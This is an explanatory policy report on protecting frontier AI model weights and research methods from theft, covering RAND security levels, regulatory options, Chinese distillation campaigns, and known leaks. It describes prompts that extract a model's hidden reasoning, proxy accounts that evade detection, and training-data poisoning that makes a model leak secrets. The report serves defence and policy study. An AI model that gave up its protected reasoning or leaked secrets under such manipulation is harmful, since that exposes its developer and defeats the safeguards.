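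If the government waited for a confirmed theft, it would start this work after an irreversible loss. Nevo therefore recommends a two- to three-year program to create "optionality," meaning tools and sites that would let the country raise security quickly if needed, without requiring every developer to use them now. The National Security Council and the White House science office would coordinate the program, although Nevo considers each part worth doing on its own.

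The argument from lead times makes a stronger case for preparing early than for any particular budget. Many unlikely disasters would take years to prepare for, and governments can't prepare fully for all of them. How much to spend still depends on how likely theft is, how much harm a stolen model could do and how long it would stay ahead of models that anyone can download.

### From advice to government-run sites

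Those who want government action disagree about how much the government should demand or provide. CSET's proposals start with sharing threat intelligence, advice and research. In *After Mythos* (2026), the think tank IAPS proposes that the NSA's AI Security Center offer voluntary threat detection to frontier developers and to the data centers that hold their weights. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, similarly argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that self-regulation can work but that security requires collaboration with government.

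Advising companies costs the government little, but they may not find the advice useful. Interviewees complained to Mitch and colleagues that government warnings were sometimes irrelevant and came from too many agencies. In a 2019 survey cited in the RAND report, only 17 percent of technology staff who used threat intelligence named industry sharing groups as their main source, and 15 to 18 percent named a government program. Mitch and colleagues recommend asking developers what they need before building another forum, and giving them one agency to deal with. The agency could issue "tearlines", short versions of secret reports that warn of an attack without revealing the source.

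Subsidies would give companies a reason to act on the advice. The Institute for Progress wants the government to create "Special Compute Zones" for AI sites of at least 5 gigawatts, the output of several nuclear power plants. Developers would get faster permits and help financing power plants in return for meeting security requirements, and these benefits would offset the competitive disadvantage of protecting their models. The institute warns that existing federal standards would not stop the most sophisticated attackers, so the government would also have to help with design, staff screening and testing.

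The government could use its purchasing power instead. Mitch and colleagues sketch a program that would authorize developers to supply federal agencies, with stricter requirements for more sensitive data. Developers would need the equivalent of SL1 to SL3 for models handling data such as personnel records, and SL5 for models handling secret and top secret material. If RAND was right in 2024 that nobody could reach SL5, no developer could have qualified for the highest tier then. The program would also leave out developers that do not sell to the government. It would have to cover developers' own systems, because agencies can now use commercial models through approved cloud services even if the developer does not apply the same controls where it builds them.

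Binding standards would apply to every developer above a threshold. Arnold wants the riskiest models kept in government-audited data centers and handled by staff with federal clearances, and would treat the models and the methods for making them as state secrets. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. Arnold's plan goes further than a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to require developers to disclose their safety tests and plans. Arnold supports disclosure but argues that it can't protect a developer from espionage.

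RAND's hypothetical version of binding standards sorts developers by the number of calculations used to train a model. Those above 10²⁶ would need a plan to resist attacks by states, regular audits and tests by government hackers. Every covered developer would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The requirements would broadly correspond to SL3 and SL4. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day, up to perhaps 2 percent of annual revenue. At Anthropic's second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion, the limit would be about $930 million a year. Fines would take six months to reach that limit, which is about half of what the company spent on computing in an average month of that quarter. The regulator could also suspend training, which would probably matter more to a large developer than the fines.

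Finally, the government could build the secure sites itself. Nevo proposes a feasibility study, then small pilots that run finished models, and eventually full-scale SL5 data centres. The government would own these and operate them with private partners, as it does with the Department of Energy's National Laboratories. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* describes closer ties between those laboratories and AI companies as an opportunity to strengthen defence research, but one that makes intellectual property theft more damaging. Gladstone AI's report considers a larger government-backed project, including who would own and fund it, whereas Arnold thinks a full Manhattan Project equivalent may be unnecessary. A shared site of any size would put several developers' models behind the same defences, so one failure could expose them all.

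### How security rules have worked in other industries

Mitch and colleagues compared American programs that require private organizations to protect dangerous materials, infrastructure or sensitive data. Their text counts seven, but the overview lists these eight:

| Program | How it works | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Electric grid (NERC) | An industry body wrote voluntary standards, which Congress made enforceable in 2005 | Some companies did not fully follow the voluntary rules; a 2019 review found gaps in the cybersecurity standards |
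| Payment cards (PCI DSS) | An industry council sets detailed rules and uses outside scans to check them | Some scanners missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates |
| High-risk chemical sites (CFATS) | The government sets 18 goals and lets sites choose how to meet them | Officials did not review cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade; the legal authority expired in 2023 |
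| Nuclear plants | Operators need a federal license and undergo inspections | Operators can't opt out, and the regulator can suspend or revoke a license |
| Classified contracts (NISP) | Contractors must follow detailed procedures | One security manager found the rules clear; small firms found them a barrier |
| Defence contracts (DFARS) | Contractors at first certified their own cybersecurity | A 2019 audit found missing safeguards, and the Pentagon later required outside assessments for many contractors |
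| Federal cloud services (FedRAMP) | Providers need authorization at one of three levels | Delays led some agencies to use unauthorized services |
| Health records (HIPAA) | More than a million organizations follow partly flexible rules | Audits found widespread violations, while the number of investigators fell 30 percent between 2010 and 2023 |

These cases give little support to relying on promises alone. When officials checked defence contractors and health organizations that had been assessing themselves, they found that many lacked basic protections. The electricity body asked Congress for legal powers because some members ignored its voluntary rules. But the chemical program's guidance went out of date despite the program's legal powers, and federal agencies worked around an authorization process because it had too few staff.

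AI would be easier to oversee because a regulator would have only a handful of frontier developers to inspect instead of a million health organizations, but harder because the technology changes quickly and the government may lack the experts to keep up. Detailed rules are easier to enforce but can encourage companies to comply on paper without improving security, while flexible goals can adapt to new threats but need skilled inspectors to judge each company's plan. Mitch and colleagues therefore combine the two in their sketch of binding rules, with fixed basic measures and flexible goals for resisting theft by states.

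The comparison mostly shows whether organizations followed rules, not whether the rules kept attackers out. Mitch and colleagues could not determine which approach produced the best security, because too little data is public. They also interviewed relatively few current employees of AI developers. Their ratings of the options for AI are therefore informed judgments about untried programs. They rated binding standards highest for security and lowest for limiting the burden on industry.

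### Cost, speed, small firms and staff

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centers would require "tens of billions" of dollars. That is a large public expense, but Anthropic alone plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing. Nevo's estimate also includes the data centers themselves, so it doesn't show how much the extra security would cost. IAPS wants a small pilot to measure this before the government commits to more, which seems sensible, since nobody yet has the numbers to settle the objection about cost.

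Critics also fear that strict rules would slow American research while Chinese companies continue at full speed. Nevo replies that developing an option does not slow anyone down. This is persuasive for research and pilot sites, but once developers use the strongest measures, they will face the productivity losses that RAND expects from SL4 upwards.

Aschenbrenner's argument suggests a different reply, that a lead is worth little if a rival can steal it. IAPS puts China's AI industry seven to eight months behind the American frontier. If security slowed American developers by 10 percent, they would lose about 1.2 months of progress a year. Suppose a theft would erase the whole lead. By a rough calculation, security would then save more of the lead than it used up if it lowered the yearly chance of theft by more than about 16 percentage points (1.2 ÷ 7.5). The required reduction would be smaller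 if security slowed work less, and larger if the thief could not keep up after stealing one model, which is likely when the thief lacks the methods and chips to build the next.

Small firms have better evidence for their complaint. Many businesses with fewer than 50 employees told earlier researchers that the rules for classified work and defence cybersecurity kept them out of federal contracting. Supporters of AI security rules reply that only a few rich companies train frontier models, so the government can exempt everyone else, but that depends on where it sets the threshold. In RAND's example, any model trained with more than 10²³ calculations would need a security plan and yearly audits. Training a model with 10 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²³, using the common estimate of six calculations per weight per token. On chips that each perform 400 trillion useful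 calculations a second, that is about 83,000 chip-hours, or $125,000 to $250,000 at the rental prices assumed by Denain and Wu. A start-up could afford this training run more easily than the audits. RAND offers its thresholds only as illustrations, and Arnold's approach of leaving low-risk models unregulated would avoid much of this burden.

Security could also drive away researchers who dislike surveillance or can't get a clearance. The Institute for Progress recommends stronger staff screening and measures to attract the best AI talent from abroad, but these two goals may conflict. Nevo proposes that CISA and the Pentagon's vetting agency design screening that keeps hiring efficient. Developers could reduce the conflict by applying the strictest checks only to the few people who can copy weights. This would protect the weights while keeping staff losses tolerable, but many more researchers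 know the methods behind the models, and some of them would remain unvetted.

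## The case that weights are no longer the main thing to protect

Besides stealing weights, a rival can train its own model on an American model's answers, learn the methods from someone who knows them, or download a published model that is a few months behind. If it can get most of what it wants in these ways, governments that focus on weights, and vet only the few people who can copy them, are protecting too little.

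### How distillation works

A company that distills a competitor's model usually starts with its own model, called the student, which has already learned language and general knowledge from trillions of tokens of text. The company writes or generates prompts that cover the skills it wants, such as fixing software, and sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher. It throws out the bad answers, which it can identify automatically for code by running the code. It then trains the student on the remaining prompts and answers, adjusting the student's weights to make each token of the teacher's answers more likely.

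Distillers particularly want the teacher model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before its answer, because it shows the student model how to reach a solution. A developer can hide this reasoning from customers, but distillers try to recover it. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes one method, a prompt that gets a model to answer first and then describe how it might have reached that answer.

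At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens of a model's answers would cost $250,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of the largest training runs. But 10 billion tokens is 1 percent or less of the text used in the first round of training, so distillation can't replace that round. It helps most in later rounds, when developers use much less data to teach a model to reason, write code and use tools. The distiller still needs a capable student model and the chips to train it.

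### The White House memorandum of April 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of creating 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Next Web reports that these accounts generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages roughly 670 per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach, so a developer has to look for patterns across many accounts to spot a distillation campaign.

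On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent a memorandum on distillation to the heads of US departments and agencies. He wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American frontier models, using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions) to expose proprietary information. He promised to share intelligence with American companies and explore ways to hold the perpetrators accountable. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that this would worry Chinese developers.

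The distillation campaigns in the memorandum used accounts on services that the companies offer, but some coverage made them sound like break-ins. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), for example, described foreign entities as "cracking into" American networks.

In the memorandum, quoted by Asia Times, Kratsios also conceded that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". According to ASIS International, the commercial danger is that foreign companies can release products that appear to perform comparably on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. They can also remove the original's safeguards. A copy that does well only on selected benchmarks may still take customers from American companies, but it would be less useful to an intelligence service that needs the original's best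 abilities.

### The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI made much more specific allegations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They wrote that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

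| Company | Alleged period | What it allegedly took |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | From late 2024 | Reasoning and specialized skills, for its R1 and V3 models |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 and from GPT-4o for Kimi K2 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Software engineering, customer service and other skills from Claude and GPT-5, for its own models |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Reasoning and software engineering from Claude and Gemini, for its M2 model |
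| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Coding and agent skills from Claude and GPT models, for its Step 4 model |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus |

The agencies described a gray market of "transfer stations", intermediaries that pass on requests and hide their origin. The companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. Their software switched routes if an American company blocked one, and they checked the quality of the answers in case that company had started to degrade them.

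The advisory is less specific about how the agencies know this. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, it lists the models and skills involved but does not explain how investigators traced the answers into the training of particular Chinese models. Some details are also inconsistent. The agencies date DeepSeek's distillation for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of source models includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek updated R1 and V3 after their first release, but that doesn't explain how it could have used these two models by mid-2025. The Moonshot list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can query without a fake account.

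These problems weaken the account of who copied what, but not necessarily the main allegation. OpenAI and Anthropic have told Congress that they detected distillation campaigns from China, though they have a commercial interest in saying so. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* adds evidence from Chinese publications, including work on distilling frontier reasoning and on avoiding detection. Researchers affiliated with the military, the defence industry and the Chinese Academy of Sciences did much of the work on avoiding detection. Their papers show that Chinese institutions want to distill American models and have studied how, but they don't show that the six companies did what the agencies allege.

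The agencies also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and RAND cited a separate estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. The $5.6 million figure is therefore not good evidence of what it costs to catch up, with or without distillation.

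The agencies wrote only that the campaigns were "likely" carried out with the Chinese government's awareness. The Next Web points out that this does not mean the government directed them. China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry did not deny that distillation takes place. It called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* in the state-run Global Times. It also threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment.

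The charge of a double standard has some merit. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American developers face lawsuits for training on copyrighted work without permission. The agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate, but object to the scale of the campaigns and to how the companies behind them got access.

They recommended that developers look for suspicious accounts and prompts, share information with one another and with cloud providers, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and have no way to know.

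### Methods that fit into a conversation

Someone who distills a model imitates what it can do, while someone who learns how the developer built it can use the same methods for later models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND study published in July, applies the 2024 framework to such methods. Its examples include the transformer architecture used in today's language models, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to improve the model.

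Better methods reduce the computing power a developer needs. For language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, the computing power required to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a rival whose methods are a year out of date needs about 2.8 times as much computing power to train an equally good model. Stealing the newer methods would remove this disadvantage, which would especially help a country short of advanced chips.

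The RAND team therefore considers some insights, in some respects, "more strategically valuable than any single model". But an organization needs chips, data and skilled engineers to turn a method into a model, while someone with stolen weights can use them almost at once. Criminals would usually prefer the weights. A company or state with a strong AI program might prefer the methods.

Methods are also easier to steal than weights. At the limit of 10 megabits per second discussed earlier, a 2-terabyte file of weights takes 18.5 days to leave the network, while a 2,000-word description of a training method, about 12 kilobytes of text, takes a hundredth of a second. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that even an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A developer can keep weights off laptops, but its researchers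 need the methods in their code, notes and meetings.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors. They count 38 as inherited from the 2024 framework and six as new:

- watching or listening from outside a building
- hiding recording devices inside it
- looking over someone's shoulder
- getting information from former employees
- drawing out secrets in a seemingly innocent conversation, known as elicitation
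- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets

Some of the older vectors also work better for stealing methods than for stealing weights. A photograph of a screen captures almost nothing of a terabyte file, but it might show the few lines of code that contain a key method. An AI coding assistant with access to a company's entire codebase could reveal a restricted method to an employee who isn't allowed to see it.

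The study defines five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), matched to the same five classes of attacker. These levels add to suitable protection for the weights. ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly ordinary good practice, such as monitoring devices for intrusions, sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it, and following set procedures when employees leave. At ISL3, the organization classifies its secrets and divides them into compartments, each with its own list of authorized people. It also bans personal devices from AI research and monitors staff for unusual behaviour.

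Under ISL4, researchers would have to report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and take vacations, partly so that colleagues might notice irregularities while they were away. The company would separate compartments cryptographically and ban AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. ISL5 would add government-style clearances, a ban on remote work on protected insights, and on-site living quarters. Nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, although AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

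The study drew on 20 experts, compared with 32 for the 2024 report, and only one of the 20 listed AI research as an area of expertise. Participants agreed on the importance of compartments and insider threats. Some with a background in conventional cybersecurity questioned whether shielded rooms and soundproofing were worth the money, while most from the intelligence community thought them essential against states. The study doesn't estimate how much damage the theft of a particular method would do, so its case that methods are hard to protect is stronger than its case that companies should accept the restrictions of ISL4 or ISL5.

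### Models that anyone can download

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. In written testimony to the House select committee on China, Mahmood cites an Epoch AI finding from January that Chinese models had been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. The January figure covers a longer period and compares countries, so the two figures don't show that the gap shrank from seven months to four.

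Both estimates predate Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July and claims matches leading Western models such as Claude Fable 5. If the American agencies are right that Moonshot trained it on data from Fable 5, anyone can now download abilities that came partly from a closed American model, even though nobody stole Anthropic's weights. Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the release compressed a year of unresolved policy debate into a single news cycle.

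Some American companies use Chinese models. A House investigation began in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). The Republican chairs of that committee and the select committee on China published a report in November, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They found that startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, effective and easy to customize. They called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models, a goal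 the White House's AI Action Plan also supports.

The House report is about what Chinese models might do inside American systems, but it also bears on the value of stolen weights. Airbnb and Anysphere can choose any model and still find uses for Chinese ones, so being a few months behind evidently matters little for much commercial work. It could matter far more to a state that wants to break into a well-defended network.

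Export controls can't take back weights that a developer has published, but they can still limit the supply of chips. By the earlier estimate, one copy of Kimi K3 needs about eighteen chips, and controls are unlikely to keep so few from a determined buyer. Running 10,000 copies at once, to search for software flaws or carry out AI research, would take about 180,000 chips, which would be much harder to get. Distillers also need chips to train their student models, so IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that the White House should expand the April memorandum to cover access to advanced chips. Chip controls work the same way whether a rival stole, distilled or downloaded its model.

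### Why the weights could still matter most

Kratsios's concession supports those who would still put protecting weights first. If distilled copies lack the original's full performance, a state that wants that performance still has to steal the weights. Stolen weights would also improve distillation, because a thief could read the model's full reasoning and see the probability it assigns to every possible next token, which gives a student model more information than the finished text does.

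Outsiders cannot query or download an unreleased model, so they also cannot distill it through customer accounts. They would have to steal the weights, break into the internal service that runs the model, or learn how the developer made it. The strongest models are often unreleased, at least for a time, and the draft SL5 standard assumes that some companies will keep theirs for internal use. Weight security may therefore matter more for unreleased models than for products already on sale.

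Nevo and colleagues already included distillation among their attack vectors in 2024, so a security plan based on their report should address it. Many of the other measures they recommend, such as isolated networks and vetted staff, do little to stop a paying customer from collecting a model's answers. But these measures do help protect a developer's methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a thief can learn some of those methods from the weights, so a company that stopped guarding its weights would also expose some of its methods.

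### How fast a stolen model loses its value

The disagreement depends largely on how long a stolen model stays better than what the thief could get legally. If an open model catches up four months after a closed model's release, weights stolen on the release date give the thief a four-month lead, and weights stolen three months earlier give a seven-month lead. If the gap shrinks to one month, these leads fall to one month and four months. A shorter gap therefore makes released models much less valuable to steal, but unreleased ones keep most of their value.

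A few months can be enough to do lasting damage. An intelligence service could use a stolen model to find software flaws, which can stay hidden for years, and exploit them long after the model was out of date. It could also use the model to speed up its own AI research and keep the results. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some methods give an advantage for only weeks, while others might remain uniquely valuable for years.

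The size of the gap is uncertain too. If distilled models do better on selected benchmarks than in other work, as Kratsios suggested, benchmark comparisons understate the gap. The comparisons also cover only models that outsiders can test. The case for guarding weights depends more on how far the developers' unreleased models are ahead of the best open ones, which only the developers can measure.

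## What is known about thefts, attempts and laboratory defences

The weights of two notable models have leaked since 2023, and thieves have taken research methods, chip designs and training data from American AI companies and one of their suppliers. As of early December 2026, no government, court or developer appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights.

### The public cases

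| When | Incident | What got out | Who did it | Weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Theft from Google | Thousands of pages on data centers and chips | Linwei Ding, an employee | No |
| 2023 | Leak of Meta's LLaMA | The model | Unknown | Yes |
| 2023 | Intrusion at OpenAI | Information on how the company develops its technology | An outside hacker | No |
| January 2024 | Leak of a Mistral model | The model, in compressed form | A customer's employee | Yes |
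| March 2026 | Exposure of Anthropic's files | Nearly 3,000 internal documents | Anthropic, by mistake | No |
| March 2026 | Publication of Claude Code's source code | About 500,000 lines of code | Anthropic, by mistake | No |
| April 2026 | Breach of Mercor, a data supplier | Four terabytes of data | Hackers | No |
| April 2026 | Unapproved access to Claude Mythos | Use of the model | A group of outsiders | Not reported |

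RAND was referring to the two weight leaks when it counted one case, "and arguably two", in which a leading model's weights got out permanently. Meta had given LLaMA's weights to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted the files for anyone to download. When the Mistral model appeared online in January 2024, Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. The model performed nearly as well as GPT-4, but not quite, which is presumably why RAND hesitated to count it.

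In both cases the developer had given its weights to other people, so nobody had to break into its systems. RAND lists five settings in which a model needs protection, including one where a separate organization runs its own copy. A developer that sells only a model's answers avoids this risk.

The intruder at OpenAI got into internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its models, according to *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). Toner, who now leads CSET, was on OpenAI's board until 2023. The New York Times made the intrusion public in July 2024 and reported that OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. A staff forum may reveal valuable methods even though it contains no weights.

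Mercor supplies training data to leading American developers, and Toner thinks much of what the hackers took would probably be useful for training advanced models. They took four terabytes, about as much data as someone stealing model weights would have to move. The breach shows that size alone does not protect a file, though frontier developers may limit outgoing data more strictly than Mercor did.

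### The case of Linwei Ding

The Ding case is unusually well documented because it went to trial. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), prosecutors said he began stealing files three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him. The files described the hardware and software that Google's data centers use to train large models, and included chip blueprints. Business Today (2026) reported that he founded Zhisuan, a Chinese company that proposed to train large models, in 2023 and also applied to a Chinese government-sponsored talent program. *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) quotes Ding's message to a Chinese chat group about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade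 it".

In March 2024, prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with four counts of trade-secret theft (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*). They expanded the charges in February 2025, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The Justice Department's press release, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, said the theft was for the benefit of the People's Republic of China.

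On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that intent or knowledge. The trial evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Chhabria upheld the seven theft convictions, each carrying up to ten years in prison. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one year minus a day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. He also imposed a fine, which Miller (2026) reports as $2,500 in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* and Business Today reports as $25,000. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

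The August ruling weakens some earlier claims about Chinese espionage. Mahmood told Congress in April that an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers had prompted Ding's thefts, and that they were meant to help China's national AI program. The judge found too little evidence that Ding had that purpose. The case still shows that an employee can take large amounts of secret material for a Chinese business. Ding was disorganized and still copied thousands of pages from Google, so a trained spy in the same job could probably have taken more.

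Mahmood also worries about pressure on other employees, because Chinese law requires citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work. Mahmood cites a 2022 count in which about 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American laboratories and research institutions had earned their first degree in China. This gives a rough idea of how many people Chinese agencies might try to pressure, but it doesn't show how many they have approached, and most researchers have no need to copy weights.

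### Anthropic's lapses in spring 2026

Anthropic had three security lapses in March and April 2026. First, a default setting in its content management system made uploaded files public, which exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents and revealed an unreleased model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning*. Second, the company published the source code of its coding agent through a packaging error (OECD, *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms*, 2026). Third, outsiders reportedly got access to Mythos, a model Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release, by guessing its location. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) calls this a leak, but using a model is different from having its weights, and Anthropic can still shut such users out.

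RAND's lowest security levels are meant to prevent mistakes like the first two lapses. Keeping sensitive data internal is an SL1 measure, and the SL2 benchmark includes monitoring how systems are configured and making secure settings the default. A company might be careless with its website and still guard its weights well, since it can keep them on separate systems with much stricter controls. But RAND lists incorrect configuration as one of the 38 attack vectors for stealing weights, and the same company's staff configure both the website and the systems that hold the weights.

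### Whether a state has already stolen frontier weights

Mahmood cites an October 2024 OpenAI report that a Chinese espionage group tried to get into the company by sending employees personalized, deceptive emails. An employee's stolen login could be a first step towards the weights, but it could equally be used to read messages or research documents.

Mahmood goes much further and says insiders believe that hostile states regularly steal frontier weights. The source is Gladstone AI's report *America's Superintelligence Project*, which also considered it almost certain that China had penetrated every American frontier developer. Mahmood repeats a joke from the report, told by researchers at one developer, that their employer should call itself "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China is probably spying on everything it does. A belief among unnamed insiders is much weaker evidence than a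 case with a known model, date and thief, but it deserves some weight because people who work at these companies may know about weaknesses that outsiders don't.

Six days after Mahmood's testimony, Toner gave the Senate a list of trade secrets stolen from the AI industry. It included OpenAI's methods, Google's hardware designs and Mercor's data. It did not include any model weights, although Toner calls models the developers' "crown jewels" and a confirmed theft of weights would have been the most important item on the list.

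The distillation campaigns alleged by the NSA, CISA and FBI are also some evidence that model weights are not routinely stolen. A Chinese company that had the weights of Claude or GPT could distill from its own copy, and would not need to pay for millions of exchanges through disguised accounts. This argument applies only if stolen weights reach companies, though. An intelligence service might keep a stolen model to itself, because sharing it would make discovery more likely.

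### Why silence is weak evidence

The public knows about the LLaMA and Mistral leaks because the leakers posted the files. A state that stole weights would try to keep its copy secret, and the developer might not notice the theft. A developer that did notice might say nothing. OpenAI's 2023 intrusion, which did not involve weights, stayed out of the news for at least six months. If an intelligence agency discovered a theft by spying on the thief, announcing it could reveal how the agency knew.

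RAND reports that most of the well-resourced state attacks known to its national security experts never became public, and that most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone finds them. It cites a 2013 Washington Post report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, a figure that became public only through leaked documents. It also cites 2023 testimony in which the FBI director implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. Weights have been an obvious target for only a few years, so a theft in 2025 could easily still be undiscovered.

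The lack of publicly reported thefts is more reassuring if such thefts usually become public. Suppose someone initially sees a 30 percent chance that a state has stolen frontier weights. Hearing of no theft should lower that estimate to about 8 percent if the public would have learned of a theft 80 percent of the time, but only to about 28 percent if the public would have learned of it 10 percent of the time.

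The absence of publicly known thefts by states is stronger evidence against the claim that states steal weights "regularly" than against the claim that one has done so once or twice. If each theft independently had a 10 percent chance of becoming public, ten thefts would all stay secret about 35 percent of the time, and thirty would do so only about 4 percent of the time. However, the thefts may not be independent. If a state used the same undiscovered method each time, all of them could stay hidden.

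The public record could look the same if every attempt had failed, because developers and governments have reasons to keep quiet about failed attacks too. The lack of public cases is therefore not a sign of successful espionage either.

### How well developers protect their weights

Large technology companies and spy agencies have suffered serious breaches despite investing heavily in security. RAND's examples include Google, where hackers were able to alter source code, and Microsoft, where the group Lapsus$ stole source code. The CIA lost control of some of its hacking tools, which WikiLeaks then obtained. Frontier developers are younger than these organizations but have the advantage of being able to concentrate on protecting a few very large files. Anthropic's chief information security officer said in 2023 that thinking about how to protect the weights took up "almost half of my time"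 (quoted in Mahmood).

Developers have also published policies that require stronger security for more capable models. Anthropic released its first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. RAND found in May 2024 that such policies often specified which attackers a model should be secured against, but did not yet include concrete plans for doing so. Without those plans, outsiders can't tell whether a company has taken on a demanding task or only stated a goal. For example, a company that promises to resist criminal groups should plan for unreported software flaws, since RAND assumes such groups may know of some.

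A policy may also require too little security for the dangers it describes. Toner observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all describe severe risks from models they might soon build, such as enabling amateurs to carry out biological attacks. Terrorist groups with substantial resources might want such a model, but SL2, the level in the Google DeepMind plan that Nevo criticized, is not meant to stop them.

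Outsiders can't easily establish whether a company has met a security target, even a clear one. RAND calls deciding which real systems meet which security requirements "a challenging and even controversial task", partly because experts disagree about the requirements. Companies also can't fully describe their defences in public without helping attackers. For sensitive information about AI development in general, Toner suggests letting an independent auditor work inside the company under a non-disclosure agreement. An auditor of weight security could look for unmonitored copies, test the limits on outgoing data and try to take the weights, then publish the result without explaining how to repeat the attack.

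### How AI changes attack and defence

AI models have become much better at finding software flaws since RAND estimated its feasibility scores in 2024. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Developers aiming for SL5 are copying the protections used for classified systems, so if Warner's claim is accurate, even the strongest planned defences for weights could be inadequate.

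*Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reports a more cautious account from an unnamed US official, who said that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. To use a flaw, an attacker has to reach the affected machine, write code that works on it and avoid detection. An isolated network makes reaching the machine much harder. Anthropic carried out the test with intelligence agencies as part of Project Glasswing, its program to find and fix flaws in critical software, so the result may not indicate what an outsider could do without the agencies' cooperation. The NSA declined to comment.

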